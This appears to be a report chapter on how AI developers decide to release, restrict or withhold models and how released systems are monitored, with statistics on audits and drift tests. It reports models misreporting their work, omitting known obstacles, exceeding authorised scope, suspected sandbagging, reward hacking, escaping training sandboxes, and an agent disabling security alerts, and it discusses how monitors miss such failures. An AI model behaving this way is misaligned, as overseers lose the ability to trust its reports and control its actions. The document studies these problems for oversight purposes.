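The calculation also covers only the attackers and the route to harm the developer has chosen. It leaves out well-funded groups, and it works poorly where a few answers are enough to cause serious harm or an attack takes only days. In those cases a month is too long to take to respond, and Clymer and colleagues leave this problem unsolved. A developer facing such a risk can't rely on repairing its filters after the first successful attack, so it may have to limit access to the model from the start.

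## Deciding to release, restrict or withhold

Tests of a model and its filters usually give mixed results. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, the model follows security restrictions and resists jailbreaks better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it refuses fewer harmless requests. But it is also much more capable at hacking, and its chain of thought is less useful for detecting misconduct. The people deciding on release have to weigh such results against one another, and they can do so consistently only if they have agreed beforehand which results may offset which others.

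### Combining results that disagree

A hard limit is a requirement that no benefit can offset. A tradeable mark can be lower if something else makes up for it. Some questions cannot be scored, so the institution has to answer them in a written argument.

Suppose a hospital is choosing among three AI assistants that draft replies to patients. It will accept at most one dangerous error per 10,000 drafts, and a nurse needs eight minutes to rewrite a bad draft.

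| | Assistant A | Assistant B | Assistant C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous errors per 10,000 drafts (95% upper limit) | 0.8 | 2.1 | 0.9 |
| Minutes saved per draft, before rewriting | 2.0 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| Drafts that need rewriting | 10% | 4% | 2% |
| Minutes saved per draft, after rewriting | 1.2 | 2.7 | 1.3 |

Assistant B saves the most time but misses the hard limit, so the hospital rejects it before comparing anything else. B could have ranked first if the hospital had averaged a safety score with a time score. Of the other two, C saves slightly more time. But if a rewrite took only five minutes, A would save 1.5 minutes and C 1.4, so the hospital should measure the rewriting time before it sees the results.

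None of these figures shows whether nurses will still read every draft carefully after months of good ones. The written argument has to cover this, for example with evidence from the previous version. It should also state what would prove it wrong, such as nurses approving more than one in ten drafts that contain a planted error.

Some results also change how much weight others deserve. In the simulation of Codex tasks, Astra received 34 serious flags and Sol received 73, but Astra's less revealing chain of thought may have made its misconduct harder to detect. Assuming every flag was correct and the monitor caught 90% of Sol's serious actions, Astra's advantage would disappear if the monitor caught fewer than 42% of Astra's. A drop that large seems unlikely in ordinary work, since OpenAI found evasion largely in tests where it told the model to evade its monitors. Even so, decision-makers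 should treat lower monitorability as a reason to doubt the other results, rather than simply subtract it from a total score.

### Matching the decision to the evidence

| Decision | Evidence that fits it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Release as requested | The system meets every hard limit across the whole intended use | A drafting assistant that passes for every ward it will serve |
| Release with fewer functions or users | The system meets the limits only without some functions, or only for some users | GPT-6 Astra |
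| Add safeguards and test again | A filter or a refusal can block the failure, and testers have measured how often it does | A chatbot that gives dangerous chemistry advice |
| Retrain and test again | The failure comes from the model's own behaviour in many kinds of work | The work planned after GPT-6.1 Astra |
| Withhold | The system misses a hard limit, and no restriction or safeguard has been shown to fix this | GPT-6.1 Astra |

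Restricting access helps only if the risk is concentrated in the functions or users that the developer removes. If 5% of users would cause 90% of the harm and the developer can identify them, excluding them removes most of the risk. If the model causes harm equally often for every user, excluding 5% of users removes only 5% of the risk.

### How developers' frameworks set thresholds

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets safeguards according to what a model can do in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (speeding up AI research). Under the April 2025 version, a model with High capability in any of these areas needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model with Critical capability also needs them during development.

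OpenAI explains in Astra's case that a model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human direction. "Many" and "well-protected" have no numerical thresholds, so people have to judge whether a model's test scores amount to this ability.

The same is true of self-improvement. For GPT-6.2, OpenAI tested whether the models could find out why research experiments had failed, write faster programs for its chips and shorten the training of a small language model. It concluded that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached High but GPT-6.2 Sol had not. thezvi considers these tests too narrow to give a full picture but good enough when combined with OpenAI's experience of using the models internally.

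The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that in August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, much of which dates from 2023, because its models were approaching or crossing the framework's thresholds. Better knowledge of the risks can justify new thresholds. But a developer that changes them while its models are crossing them should also report how each model would fare under the old ones, because otherwise outsiders cannot tell whether the standard has dropped.

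Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy links capabilities to safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy around published risk reports and safety roadmaps, and dropped an earlier pledge to pause development if adequate safeguards were missing. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines Critical Capability Levels for abilities such as giving substantial help with cyberattacks. The September 2025 version requires a review of a model's safety case before an external launch if the model reaches a relevant level.

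| Criterion | Number or judgement |
|---|---|
| OpenAI: Critical level in cybersecurity | Judgement, informed by test scores |
| OpenAI: staying within scope and reporting honestly | Judgement in the bar stated for GPT-6.1 Astra |
| OpenAI: pausing suspicious activity | Number: 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm |
| Anthropic: wait before internal use | Number: 14 days |
| Google DeepMind: adequacy of safeguards | Judgement, based on a safety case |

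The numbers in this table are time limits, unlike the pass marks calculated earlier, which limit how often a model may fail.

### GPT-6 Astra: released with restrictions

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI determined that Astra might have Critical cyber capabilities. The company extended its monitoring to all use of the model with tools, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports. It also left many training and testing jobs on hold until it could move them to more secure environments.

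Before releasing Astra on 3 September, OpenAI had said that only a group of testers could initially use it for advanced cybersecurity work, and that a programme called Daybreak Blue would later widen access for defenders. This restriction addresses people who would misuse Astra's hacking skills. It does less to prevent a model from attacking someone unasked during ordinary work, which AISI observed in simulation later that month. OpenAI relies on Astra's training and on monitoring to address that risk, and it extended the monitoring to all customer use of Astra with tools.

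OpenAI also reported that, according to retrospective tests, its product safeguards at the time would have prevented the Hugging Face breach. This is useful evidence that the safeguards work against one known attack, but it is little evidence about attacks that take a different route.

OpenAI's published results changed during the launch. Fortune (2026) compared archived copies of the announcement and found that Astra's reported hallucination rate (how often it makes things up) fell from 4.2% to 2% within hours. Sol's fell from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI later restored both original figures. Sol's reported score on a hacking benchmark also rose from 5.5% to 11.5%, and OpenAI said it was looking into changing it back. These corrections don't show that the release was a mistake, but an institution should keep a dated copy of the results it used so that others can check later whether the system met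 the pass mark.

### GPT-6.1 Astra: withheld

On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026). In some tests, the model did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking back, according to Rai's *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (2026).

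Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model fell short in staying within its scope and authorisation and in how it reports its work to users. Jain did not specify a failure-rate limit that the model had exceeded, and said that anything regarding safety and alignment involves a trade-off. If so, OpenAI can relax at least part of its standard in exchange for something else, and outsiders would need to know what it accepts in return.

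Restricting access would probably not have solved the problem, because both faults can affect anyone who gives the model a long task. The reporting fault would also be hard to catch with a filter, because detecting that a report leaves out a failed step requires information about what the model did.

Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that OpenAI kept the base model for later versions of GPT-6. The company planned to look for the root cause of the deceptive behaviour and retrain the model, using reinforcement learning (training by reward) to encourage the correct behaviour. After any repair like this, testers need cases that were not used in the training.

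### GPT-6.2 Astra: released with one measure worse

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. Bloomberg (2026) repeats the bar that the company had stated for GPT-6.1 Astra, which allows a comparison:

| Part of the stated bar | GPT-6.1 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Staying within scope and authorisation | Went beyond its authorised scope | Similar to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests |
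| Honest reporting of its work | Did not accurately disclose some actions | More likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles |
| Numerical pass mark in OpenAI's summary statements | None | None |

The summary suggests that GPT-6.2 Astra is about as good on scope as the last version OpenAI had released. It is worse at honest reporting, a fault that OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers in a separate section, "Blocker Deception". OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, which had also become worse at honest reporting. The decline in GPT-6.2 may well be much smaller, but the summary statements give no common measure or pass mark, so a reader can't tell from them why OpenAI accepted one decline and not the other.

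A non-inferiority margin would have made the decision checkable. For example, OpenAI could have announced in October that the next version must not omit obstacles in over two more tasks per hundred than GPT-6 Astra. It could then have published the upper confidence limit on the difference.

thezvi reads the card more pessimistically than OpenAI does. He expects tests to become more misleading as models improve and the challenge of aligning them to grow, so in his view similar scores mean that OpenAI is losing ground. He takes the increase in evaluation awareness as a sign that future versions will always know when someone is testing them. He also credits OpenAI with reporting the regressions plainly and says that its extra monitoring and alignment checks are worth something, though he doubts that they would be enough if it mattered most.

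He also suspects sandbagging, meaning that the model did worse than it could on tests of dangerous skills. OpenAI's High-level biology tests showed a slight decline from GPT-6 Astra, while an outside evaluator, Sequitur Research, found large improvements. Differences between the two sets of tests could also explain this discrepancy. Sandbagging would matter more in biology than in cybersecurity. OpenAI already applies its Critical safeguards to the model's hacking skills, so a low score there changes little. But it rates the model only High in biology, where an artificially low score could keep it below the Critical threshold.

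OpenAI bases its case for release partly on stronger safeguards, including wider monitoring for misaligned actions and stricter isolation of internal training, but also on the model's usefulness. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost. These gains are a good reason to prefer the new version if both versions meet the hard limits, but they don't excuse a failure to meet any of those limits.

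Independent results published after the release give OpenAI some support. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, measured reward hacking, or exploiting gaps in a scoring system to get a high score without doing the task. GPT-6.2 Astra did this 0.8% of the time across 25 scenarios, the lowest rate of any model tested, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*. Reward hacking is related to hiding obstacles from a user, but a model that rarely does one can still often do the other. Astra may also have cheated less because it recognized that it was being tested.

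### Gates before internal use

A model can cause harm before any customer can use it. The OpenAI models that breached Hugging Face were internal versions. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* describes another unreleased model that hacked its way onto the internet and published its benchmark results, although OpenAI had told it to keep them private. Developers also use internal models to write code for their successors, so a flawed model could damage the research behind later safety tests.

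OpenAI divides a model's life into research, internal use and external release, and requires a safety review before each move to the next stage, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). During research, the company can't yet rely on the model's alignment, so it depends mainly on isolation and monitoring, and trains its frontier models without live internet access. Once employees use the model, it may have access to the internet, the company's code and its Slack messages, so alignment matters more. For Astra and similar models, OpenAI added an alignment test that can block the move to internal use.

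Monitoring continues after that test. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern arising. For a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. An agent could therefore continue for about an hour. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* that OpenAI's "Control Room" can cut off a model's further output within 35 seconds of an order. OpenAI would therefore have to speed up detection and judgement to shorten the total delay.

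Anthropic waits 14 days before using a model internally. A fixed wait keeps a team from cutting its tests short to meet a deadline, but waiting alone provides no evidence. If testers run 3,000 independent tasks without a serious failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 1 in 1,000, whether the tests take two days or fourteen. A wait is most useful for work that takes time, such as reading long records of what an agent did, and it helps only if a bad result can stop the model from moving to the next stage.

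### Safety cases for training

On 29 September 2026, the day after it confirmed that it was withholding GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI published guidelines for safety cases during training. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes three parts:

- **Alignment training.** Developers check the training tasks for loopholes and penalise models that exploit them. They track whether a model recognises tests, and set thresholds that block further progress.
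- **Containment.** Developers isolate the training environment and have strong models try to break out of it. They store records of agents' actions in a form that nobody can alter.
- **Monitoring.** A live system looks for misaligned actions, alerts a person on call and can pause the run automatically.

A developer making the case for a training run has to explain how safeguards such as isolation and monitoring work together. Suppose a run contains a million tasks and the model tries to break out in one of every 10,000, or 100 times in total. If isolation stops 99% of these attempts and monitoring catches 90% of the rest in time, the developer should expect 0.1 undetected escapes. That calculation assumes each attempt has its own small chance of success. If isolation has a gap that every attempt can use, all 100 get out and monitoring misses about ten.

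A gap of this kind appeared nine days before OpenAI published the guidelines. IT之家 reports that a research model in training got limited internet access by using a configuration error in DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. A safety case should therefore include evidence from attempts to break out, as well as a description of the barriers.

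The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so their blocking thresholds for evaluation awareness didn't apply to the release of GPT-6.2 Astra, which showed more of this awareness than its predecessor. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it is difficult to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. The guidelines are a plan for building a safety case, and an outsider would still need to see the completed case for a particular run.

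### Anthropic's postponed pretraining

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay pretraining its latest model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic moved the start from November to January to improve security and alignment, and that Amodei said no specific incident had prompted the decision.

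Anthropic's delay differs from OpenAI's withholding of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had tested and found inadequate. Anthropic's model did not exist yet, so no test result could have led to the delay, and the delay is not evidence that a release gate worked. The delay gives the company more time to prepare safeguards. Amodei said Anthropic would extend it if safety progress by January was unsatisfactory, so the company decides what counts as satisfactory.

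### Company officers and outside assessors

AI companies decide for themselves whether to release, restrict or withhold a system. According to OpenAI, its Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. The people making the decisions know the system best, but their company loses money when they delay a release. This conflict of interest is the main argument for letting outsiders examine the evidence.

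On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations, which thezvi describes in detail:

| Assessor | Task | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Assess whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months |
| METR | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Narrower than the survey METR had proposed |
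| Transluce | Examine the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results on models used only internally |
| Goodfire | Analyse the inner workings of models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

OpenAI signed these agreements one day before it released GPT-6.2 Astra, so assessments under them cannot have informed the decision to release it. A second assessment by Transluce, planned for early 2027, would include information on how test results affect releases. It comes closest to an outside check of how OpenAI decides whether to release a model.

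ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the assessors will see material that outsiders normally cannot, including unreleased models, source code and training data. But Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September that embedded evaluators would have the same access as employees. thezvi points out that the assessors have no access to Slack and can speak only to certain people, and that none of the four firms will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Three safety researchers recently fired by OpenAI also regard the terms as a retreat from the promise. They have a personal dispute with the company, but anyone can check the lack of Slack access and the narrow tasks against the published terms.

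Before publication, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may then explain how the removal affects its conclusions. It can report what employees told it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Readers will therefore often know that something is missing without knowing what it was.

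### What the law requires before release

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, leaves the decision with the developer. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, explains that under this approach companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and public bodies get powers to verify their claims.

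California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026 to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, with stricter duties for those whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million. These larger developers must publish a safety framework that explains how they review risks and safeguards when deciding on release or extensive internal use. No later than the release of each new frontier model, they must also publish a report on it that includes a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risks. SB 53 does not set a maximum failure rate or require the state's approval. California can also sue after harm has occurred. According to ITPro, it has sued OpenAI over what the state's attorney general calls a "loss of control" in 80 incidents.

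New York's RAISE Act follows California's model. Developers do not have to comply with its main duties until it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, including with adversarial attacks, and to assess and reduce serious risks. It sets no numerical pass mark for these tests. The EU has postponed the Act's separate requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the kind of system. In the meantime, EU medical-device law still requires most diagnostic software to pass a conformity assessment before it goes on sale.

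## Monitoring a released system for shift and failure

A decision to release a system depends on a forecast of how it will behave in use. A staged release checks that forecast on a small group of users before everyone else gets the system, so a mistaken forecast harms fewer people.

### Opening the system in stages

Suppose a chat service gives a million answers a day. Its current version fails in 10 of every 100,000 answers, and its developer can audit 5,000 answers a day. A new version fails twice as often, which the developer doesn't yet know. If everyone gets the new version at once, it causes 100 extra failures a day and the audit covers one answer in 200. If only 1% of users get it, it causes one extra failure a day and the audit can cover half of its answers. The small release causes a hundredth of the extra failures, and the developer learns equally fast because it audits 5,000 of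 the new version's answers a day in both cases.

Trained staff make a useful first group because they are more likely to notice and report a mistake, but they don't use the system as the public does. OpenAI's employees use its models before customers do, and the company acknowledges that findings from this internal use reflect its researchers' work and may not carry over to other settings. Volunteers are often keener and more experienced than other users. A developer can therefore start with staff to catch gross faults, then continue with users picked at random. It should assign each user, rather than each answer, to a version so that no conversation switches version partway.

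While some users get the new version, the rest stay on the old one, so the developer can compare the two over the same weeks. A before-and-after comparison would mix the effect of the new version with the effects of everything else that changed. During a flu epidemic, for instance, a medical AI assistant gets different questions, and its failure rate may rise whichever version is running.

| Stage | Who uses the new version | What allows the next stage |
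|---|---|---|
| Staff | Trained employees who check every answer | No serious failure, and both logging and rollback work |
| 1% | Users chosen at random | The upper limit on the increase in failures is below the margin |
| 10% | Users chosen at random | Every important group also meets its own floor |
| Everyone | All users | None, but auditing continues |

The developer should set these conditions, and a minimum length for each stage, before the first stage begins. A stage shorter than a week can miss weekdays or weekends. If the harm to watch for is readmission to hospital within 30 days, a two-week stage is too short to measure it.

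Small release stages are much better at exposing large faults than at confirming that an error rate is low. A hospital with 200,000 drafts a year might start on one of ten wards, where pharmacists would see about 55 drafts a day and need eight weeks to read 3,000. Even if none of those contained a dangerous error, the upper limit on the rate of dangerous errors would be 1 in 1,000, ten times the rate the hospital tolerates.

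### Inputs, outputs and outcomes

| What to watch | Sepsis model | Chat assistant | When it is known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Ages, laboratory values, missing measurements | Languages, topics, length of requests | At once |
| Outputs | Share of patients who trigger an alert | Refusals, tool calls, answers that a grader flags | At once, or after grading |
| Outcomes | Which patients develop sepsis | Whether the advice helped or harmed the user | Days to months later, or never |

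Inputs can change without causing harm. In the earlier example, the overall error rose from 2.8% to 6% because group B grew and the model did worse on it. If the model had erred on 2% of the inputs in each group, the same change would not have affected the overall error.

Harm can also come without any change in the inputs. Suppose a medicines regulator halves the recommended dose of a drug. The next day, users ask a chat assistant the same questions as before and get the same answers, but the answers about that drug are now dangerous. This is called concept shift. Because the inputs and outputs haven't changed, somebody has to compare the answers with the new guidance to detect it.

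Counting a system's outputs is easy and often gives an early hint that something has changed. A test that detects 90% of sick patients and wrongly flags 5% of healthy ones will flag 6.7% of all patients when 2% are sick, and 22% when 20% are. A jump from 6.7% to 22% may therefore mean an outbreak, but a badly calibrated laboratory machine could produce the same jump, so the hospital would need to investigate to find the cause.

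### Testing whether the inputs have changed

A two-sample test compares a batch of recent cases with a reference batch. It calculates how often a difference at least as large would arise by chance if both batches came from the same distribution. DataEval's *Distribution Shift*, part of the documentation for a software library that checks data for machine learning, compares several such tests. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test is the usual starting point. For every value x of a feature such as age, it takes the share of cases at or below x in each batch, F(x) and F_ref(x), and finds the largest gap between them:

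KS = max over x of |F(x) − F_ref(x)|

This test is most sensitive to changes in the middle of the distribution. The Anderson-Darling test gives more weight to the extremes, so it is better at detecting rare events such as unusual weather. But it may also flag noise that doesn't affect the model. The Mann-Whitney test detects a change in the median and can miss a failing sensor whose readings spread out around the same median.

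Testing each feature separately raises the chance of a false alarm, as testing many categories of harm does, and Bonferroni's correction works here too. A team that mainly wants to know which features have shifted can instead limit the expected share of false alarms among the features it flags, which makes real shifts easier to detect.

Feature-by-feature tests also miss changes in how features relate to one another. If a software fault attaches laboratory results to the wrong patients, every measurement keeps the same distribution, so every single-feature test passes even though the predictions become unreliable. A test on all features together can detect this, for example by training a classifier to tell recent cases from reference cases. The further the classifier's AUROC rises above 0.5, the more the two sets of cases differ.

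With enough data, all of these tests will flag differences too small to matter. Suppose the average age of patients rises by four months, when ages have a standard deviation of about 15 years. A test would almost never detect this change with 500 patients in each batch, but with 100,000 in each, the p-value would typically be below 0.00001. One of DataEval's tests addresses this problem by treating every batch as if it contained at most 75 cases, so the average must move by about 0.2 standard deviations before the test flags a change. A hospital can also decide beforehand how large a change would affect its patients and ignore anything smaller.

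A batch test can miss a few badly damaged cases, since ten corrupted scans barely change the result for a batch of 10,000. A separate check is needed to score each scan by its distance from the reference data.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

Watching the model's confidence brings monitoring closer to what matters. For a classifier that gives class i the probability p_i, the entropy

H = −Σ p_i log p_i

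is low when one class has nearly all the probability and high when the classifier is torn between several. If entropy rises, the classifier is meeting more cases that it finds difficult. A change in lighting that alters every pixel but leaves the classifier just as sure won't trigger an alarm.

The method fails when the classifier is confidently wrong. For example, a new type of vehicle may look so much like a familiar one that the classifier mislabels it with high confidence. The suitability filter, which estimates accuracy from confidence, has the same weakness. Monitoring therefore needs at least some true labels.

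### The case for statistically valid monitoring in hospitals

In *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, Dolin, Li and colleagues argue that hospitals mostly monitor by hand, sporadically and after something has gone wrong. They cite a review that found a surveillance plan for only 9% of AI tools registered with the FDA, the American medicines and devices regulator. The review was about gaps in reporting, so some tools may have had plans that their makers didn't publish. Dolin and colleagues want every alarm to come from a statistical test with a known error rate:

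1. The hospital tests whether the inputs, or the link between inputs and outcomes, have changed since release.
2. If they have, it tests whether the model's performance has fallen by more than a tolerated amount τ.
3. If it has, the hospital looks for the groups of patients most affected, and collects labels from them to recalibrate the model.

The performance test chooses between two hypotheses:

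H₀: M_before − M_now ≤ τ

H₁: M_before − M_now > τ

where M is a measure such as accuracy. The hospital assumes that performance is acceptable until the data show otherwise, which is the reverse of the non-inferiority test at the release gate. This matters when labels are few. Suppose accuracy was 90% before release, the hospital tolerates a drop of two points, and accuracy has actually fallen to 85%. With 200 labelled cases, a test at the 5% level would raise an alarm only about 30% of the time. The hospital shouldn't read silence from such a test as evidence that the model still works.

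An average can also hide worsening performance in one group. Suppose group A has 90% of the patients and group B has 10%. If the error rate falls from 2% to 1% in group A but rises from 10% to 19% in group B, the overall rate stays at 2.8%. Dolin and colleagues therefore add a test that marks each prediction as right or wrong and checks for changes in where the errors occur.

Dolin and colleagues suggest two ways to deal with scarce labels. A hospital can use a substitute outcome that arrives sooner, such as readmission within 30 days in place of an outcome at 90 days. It can also choose which cases experts label, to make each label as informative as possible. They cite a method for choosing cases that makes a two-sample test more sensitive without raising its false-alarm rate. Another option is to label the cases where the model's predictions are least certain.

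A substitute may stop tracking the real outcome. For example, if hospitals start readmitting patients more readily, the model will appear to have got worse when it hasn't. If a hospital labels the cases the model is uncertain about, it will miss the mistakes the model makes with confidence, and it can't treat the error rate in those cases as the rate for all patients. A hospital that chooses cases this way should also label a small random sample.

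A hospital with few labels will usually rely on the inputs in step 1, so it would never reach step 2 after a change like the halved drug dose. It should therefore use the random sample to measure performance on a fixed schedule, whether or not the inputs have changed.

Dolin and colleagues reject conformal methods as the basis for monitoring, partly because these assume exchangeability, meaning that the order of the cases does not matter. They consider this assumption easily violated in hospitals, where cases from the same period, site or treatment resemble one another. But every test in their table makes a stronger assumption, that cases are independent and come from a fixed distribution. They also do not settle how to detect gradual declines or how to choose a test when a model has many inputs, and they cover only predictive models. Their argument for known error rates is sound, but a hospital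 still has to check that its data satisfy the assumptions behind those rates.

### Auditing a random sample

For a language model, a random audit is the most direct check. The service described earlier fails 10 times per 100,000 answers and audits 5,000 answers a day. In 30 days, the audit covers 150,000 answers and finds 15 failures on average, or 30 if the failure rate doubles. These counts approximately follow a Poisson distribution. An alarm set at 26 or more failures would go off in about 0.6% of 30-day periods if the rate had not changed, and in about 79% if it had doubled.

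At a million answers a day, the doubled rate has caused 3,000 extra failures by the end of those 30 days. If the alarm doesn't sound, another 3,000 follow before the next count. On average, about 3,800 extra failures occur before the alarm sounds, assuming the doubling starts on the first day of a counting period. If it starts halfway through, the first count averages only 22.5 failures and has a 26% chance of setting off the alarm.

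| Audit | Average count, normal and doubled | Alarm at | Chance of catching the doubling | Extra failures among all users by the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 a day for 7 days | 3.5 and 7 | 10 | 17% | 700 |
| 5,000 a day for 30 days | 15 and 30 | 26 | 79% | 3,000 |
| 50,000 a day for 3 days | 15 and 30 | 26 | 79% | 300 |
| 5,000 a day for 30 days, while 1% of users have the new version | 15 and 30 | 26 | 79% | 30 |

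To detect a problem, the developer needs a certain number of audited failures, however long they take to collect. At full release, each audited failure represents 200 failures among all users, so 15 extra failures in the audit represent 3,000 in use. The developer can reduce the 3,000 only by auditing a larger share of the answers or releasing the version to fewer people. A shorter audit reduces the harm done before it ends but usually misses the problem.

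The audit also depends on its grader's accuracy. A false-positive rate of 0.1% would produce about 150 false flags in 30 days, enough to hide the doubling, so people should again read every flagged answer, which here means five or six a day.

The false-alarm rate will be higher than 0.6% if the normal failure rate varies, as OpenAI's rates did from week to week. If this variation doubles the variance of the 30-day count, an alarm set at 26 will go off by mistake about 4% of the time. The normal rate is also an estimate. A developer who found 15 failures in 150,000 answers before release knows only that the rate was probably between about 6 and 16 in 100,000. Several months of counts from the previous version give a better basis for the threshold.

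### Checking every day

Few teams will wait 30 days to look at the results. If a team instead recalculates the total for the last 30 days every morning, and acts whenever it reaches 26, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is about 25%, compared with 7% for twelve separate monthly counts.

A sequential test allows for daily checks. In the example, a normal day brings 0.5 audited failures on average, and a day at the doubled rate brings 1. After n days with K failures in total, the results are

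L = 2^K · e^(−0.5n)

times as likely under the doubled rate as under the normal one. If the rate hasn't changed, L has an average of 1 on every day, and a theorem called Ville's inequality then limits the chance that L ever reaches 100 to 1%. The team can look as often as it likes and raise the alarm when L reaches 100. That takes 14 failures by day 10, 22 by day 20 or 29 by day 30. The single check on day 30 needed only 26, and the three additional failures are the price of looking every day. If the rate has doubled from the start, the alarm comes after three to four weeks on average. After a tenfold increase, it takes about two days.

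This test works poorly if the rate doubles long after release, because L shrinks while things go well. After 100 normal days, it has typically become so small that the alarm would come more than three months after the doubling. A CUSUM chart avoids this by never letting the score fall below zero:

new score = max(0, old score + 0.69 × failures today − 0.5)

The 0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2. With an alarm at 6.9, false alarms come at least 1,000 days apart on average, and the chart detects a doubling about five weeks after it begins, whenever that is. In exchange, the team gives up the guarantee against ever having a false alarm. Dolin and colleagues cite researchers who have used CUSUM charts to track drift in medical AI. Like the monthly count, both methods assume that the team knows the normal rate and that the days are independent.

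### What monitoring cannot see

A filter can hide a change in how the system behind it behaves. Suppose an agent attempts 100 harmful actions a day, and the filter stops 95 of them. A new version attempts 200, but an improved filter stops 195. A team that counts only completed actions sees 5 a day in both cases, although the agent now attempts twice as many and relies on the filter to stop them. Logging blocked actions reveals the increase. But if the filter blocks a request before it reaches the model, the log doesn't show whether the model would have refused. The developer can find out by replaying blocked requests in an isolated environment with the filter off.

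Treatment hides outcomes in a similar way. For example, 100 of 1,000 patients might become seriously ill without treatment. A model raises alerts for 120 patients, including 60 of those 100, so half of its alerts are correct and it catches 60% of cases. Staff then treat the patients with alerts and prevent half of those 60 illnesses. The records now show 30 illnesses among the patients with alerts and 40 among everyone else, so only 25% of alerts seem correct and the model seems to catch only 43% of cases. More effective treatment would lower both figures further. Retraining on these records would make the model underestimate the risk to patients who need urgent treatment.

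Results from the shadow trial are an undistorted baseline, but they go out of date. If the hospital introduces alerts one ward at a time, the wards still waiting show what happens when nobody acts on the model's output. The hospital can also withhold alerts at random for some patients, but this is defensible only while there is real doubt about whether the alerts help.

Monitors also miss failures that they weren't built to detect. No one had listed calculator hacking as a failure before GPT-5.1, so a monitor that counted only listed failures would have missed it. Even for a known failure, a steady count can hide an increase. If failures double while the monitor's recall drops from 90% to 45%, the number of flags stays the same. Recall could drop when a new model's chain of thought reveals less. A developer can detect the drop by regularly inserting known failures into the records and measuring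 how many the monitor catches.

Privacy also limits the audit, because the developer can sample only the conversations it may read. OpenAI's published forecasts, for example, leave out business customers and anyone who hasn't allowed the company to use their data. If 40% of a service's traffic is closed to auditors and the failure rate triples there, the audit won't detect the increase. Business customers could instead grade a sample of their own traffic under the developer's instructions and report only the totals. They are more likely to agree to this before signing a contract than after an incident.

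### Monitoring at OpenAI

OpenAI said on 18 November 2026 that it monitors its frontier models in most internal and external settings, and in every internal setting where they use tools. The company says the Hugging Face breach showed that isolation alone can't contain highly capable models. It also tests how reliably monitors can detect a model's mistakes or unsafe behaviour from its reasoning and actions, both during training and before release.

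Once employees use a model for real work, OpenAI relies more on real-time monitoring. According to IT之家, it mainly watches for agents that get around security restrictions, leak data or send sensitive information to unauthorised destinations. Unlike bad advice to a customer, these failures leave traces in commands and network traffic, so a monitor can look for them without waiting for an outcome.

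OpenAI's post on measuring alignment describes a monitoring failure in which an agent disabled security alerts. A user had told the agent not to send Slack messages, and it took this to include monitoring notifications. No test on inputs would have caught this, because the request was ordinary. A monitoring system should therefore raise an alarm when expected messages stop arriving.

The same post acknowledges that monitors may miss misbehaviour and that rare failures may take a long time to observe, but it doesn't report how often the monitors miss misbehaviour. Without that rate, outsiders can't tell whether few flags mean few failures. The monitoring results can still influence later decisions, since OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists post-release monitoring among the sources for the company's risk assessments.

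All of this is OpenAI's description of itself. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the four outside assessors' work covers OpenAI's monitoring systems. ITPro reports that Apollo Research will see flagged behaviour and records of interventions, which could show how OpenAI responds to alarms. METR will also examine monitoring, but its work centres on a training run, so it will provide less evidence about monitoring while customers use the system.

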